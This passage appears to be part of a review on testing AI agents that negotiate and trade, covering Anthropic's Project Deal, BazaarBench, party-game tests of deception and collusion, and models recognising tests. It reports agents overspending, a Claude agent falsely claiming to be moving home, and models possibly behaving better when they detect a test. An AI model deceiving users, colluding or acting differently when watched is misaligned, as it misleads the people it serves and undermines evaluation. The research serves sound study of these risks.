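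The comparison would be much more informative if each model had several accounts, with subjects assigned at random. The audience would still be real, which is the main attraction of the design.

### Project Deal

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a better-controlled field trial, in which Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy, and at what price. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and a week to post offers and haggle in the company's chat system, without asking the employee to approve anything.

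The same people and belongings appeared in four parallel markets. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Afterwards the employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

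The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. A few dollars may have mattered less to them than getting something they wanted.

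### How far the field trial carries over

Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared results for the same person and the same items across markets, which rules out many other explanations, such as Opus having better goods to sell. But Haiku traded only in markets where nobody handed over any goods, so the comparison of models comes from simulated trades based on real wishes. The real exchange shows that agents can make deals people will honour.

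The participants were also volunteers who worked together at the company that makes the models, and they received money to take part. Strangers and businesses might try much harder to exploit a weak agent. Both models were Claude, so the trial can't show how Opus would do against another company's agents.

A price advantage for one side is a loss for the other. Opus sold to Haiku for $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. If everyone switched to the stronger model, buyers and sellers couldn't all get better prices, although they might complete more deals.

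People's skill at giving instructions could also affect results. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found large differences in how well people instruct an agent to pursue their goals. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales after adjusting for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction, but this result covers only one kind of instruction. A trial that gives each model to different people has to assign people to models at random, or it may measure the users' skill as well as the model's.

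### When the real partner is another model

Project Deal also supports an argument for testing models on each other. If agents buy, sell and negotiate with other agents on people's behalf, testing them with a model gives them the kind of partner they will have in deployment, rather than a substitute for a person.

For such tasks, results from people may be a poor guide. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares markets of model agents with an earlier human experiment under nearly the same rules. In both, buyers depend on better-informed expert sellers. Only about 50–60% of the human sellers took part in trading. Participation among the agents was often close to 100%, but trade was concentrated on far fewer of them.

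A tester who uses models as partners still has to choose which models to use. Self-play would represent a market in which everyone has the same agent. *BazaarBench* (2026) designs its simulated market for second-hand goods more carefully. A hundred agents first trade for 30 simulated days, all running on one base model. Then 20 of them switch to the model under test, and the other 80 keep the base model. Every model under test therefore faces the same kind of partners, with the same goods and trading histories. A real market would contain agents from many companies, so the test is worth repeating with different base models, of which *BazaarBench* has three.

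Simulated markets can also reveal problems before anyone loses money. *The Automated but Risky Game* had models negotiate for consumers and merchants and found, much as Project Deal did, that different agents got significantly different results for their users. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

Even when both partners are models, each acts for a person, and a purely simulated market has to invent what that person wants. In *BazaarBench*, a language model writes each agent's persona and trading history. This matters because a bad deal can look good in the records. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which a program that checks only the price would have counted as a success.

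### Ability and inclination

Most tests with several agents are further from real use than these markets. One literature survey screened 500 search results and kept 32 papers. Of these, 26 tested whether agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, and about half tested conflicts between agents with different goals (some papers tested both). Only five tested collusion, in which agents cooperate when people wouldn't want them to, and all five used party games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Chameleon. The search wasn't exhaustive, but it suggests that testers knew little about collusion in realistic work.

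Party games are a poor way to find out whether a model would deceive or collude on its own initiative. In Werewolf, a werewolf who admits to being one loses, and all the players expect lies. A model that lies well in this role is doing what the role requires, as a good human player would. Its score shows that it can deceive, at least when its opponents are similar models, but not that it would mislead a user who asked for honest advice.

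A low score at Werewolf isn't reassuring either, because misleading one trusting user takes less skill than fooling seven suspicious players. A model might also score badly because it is reluctant to lie even in a game, in which case the score would underestimate its ability to deceive.

To measure a model's inclination to deceive, a tester needs a task that the model can complete honestly, in which deception would give it an advantage but nobody has asked for it. A second version in which deception gives no advantage shows how often the model makes false statements by mistake. *BazaarBench* is closer to this design than a party game is, because it tests for six kinds of safety failure while agents carry out ordinary trades for their users.

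The wording of the task matters even more when testing how inclined a model is to cooperate or cheat than when testing its ability. An instruction to maximise profit at any cost is already partly a request to deceive. Ye and colleagues found that even the layout of the instructions can change how often a model cooperates, so estimating these inclinations requires several versions of the prompt.

### Signs that a conversation is a test

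A measure of what a model tends to do is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it otherwise would, and Petri's Dish add-on is meant to reduce this problem.

In *PRISM-X*, simulated users' messages were so much more polished than people's that a chatbot could plausibly tell the two apart. The chatbots did behave differently with simulated users, but Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to the content and style of those users' messages. A chatbot can react to a wordy, flattering message without suspecting that a model wrote it, so the difference in behaviour isn't evidence that the chatbots recognised a test.

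To separate the two, a tester can keep the messages the same and change only what the prompt tells the model about its situation, as Long and Teplica did with the opponent's name. If telling the model that the conversation is a test changes its behaviour, results from obvious tests need a correction. If it doesn't, the reassurance is weak, because the model may not believe the statement or may already have worked out from other clues whether it is being tested. Using messages from real conversations removes many of those clues.

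Models can also misjudge their situation in real use. In Project Deal, a Claude agent arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a person chatting online instead of acting as an employee's agent.
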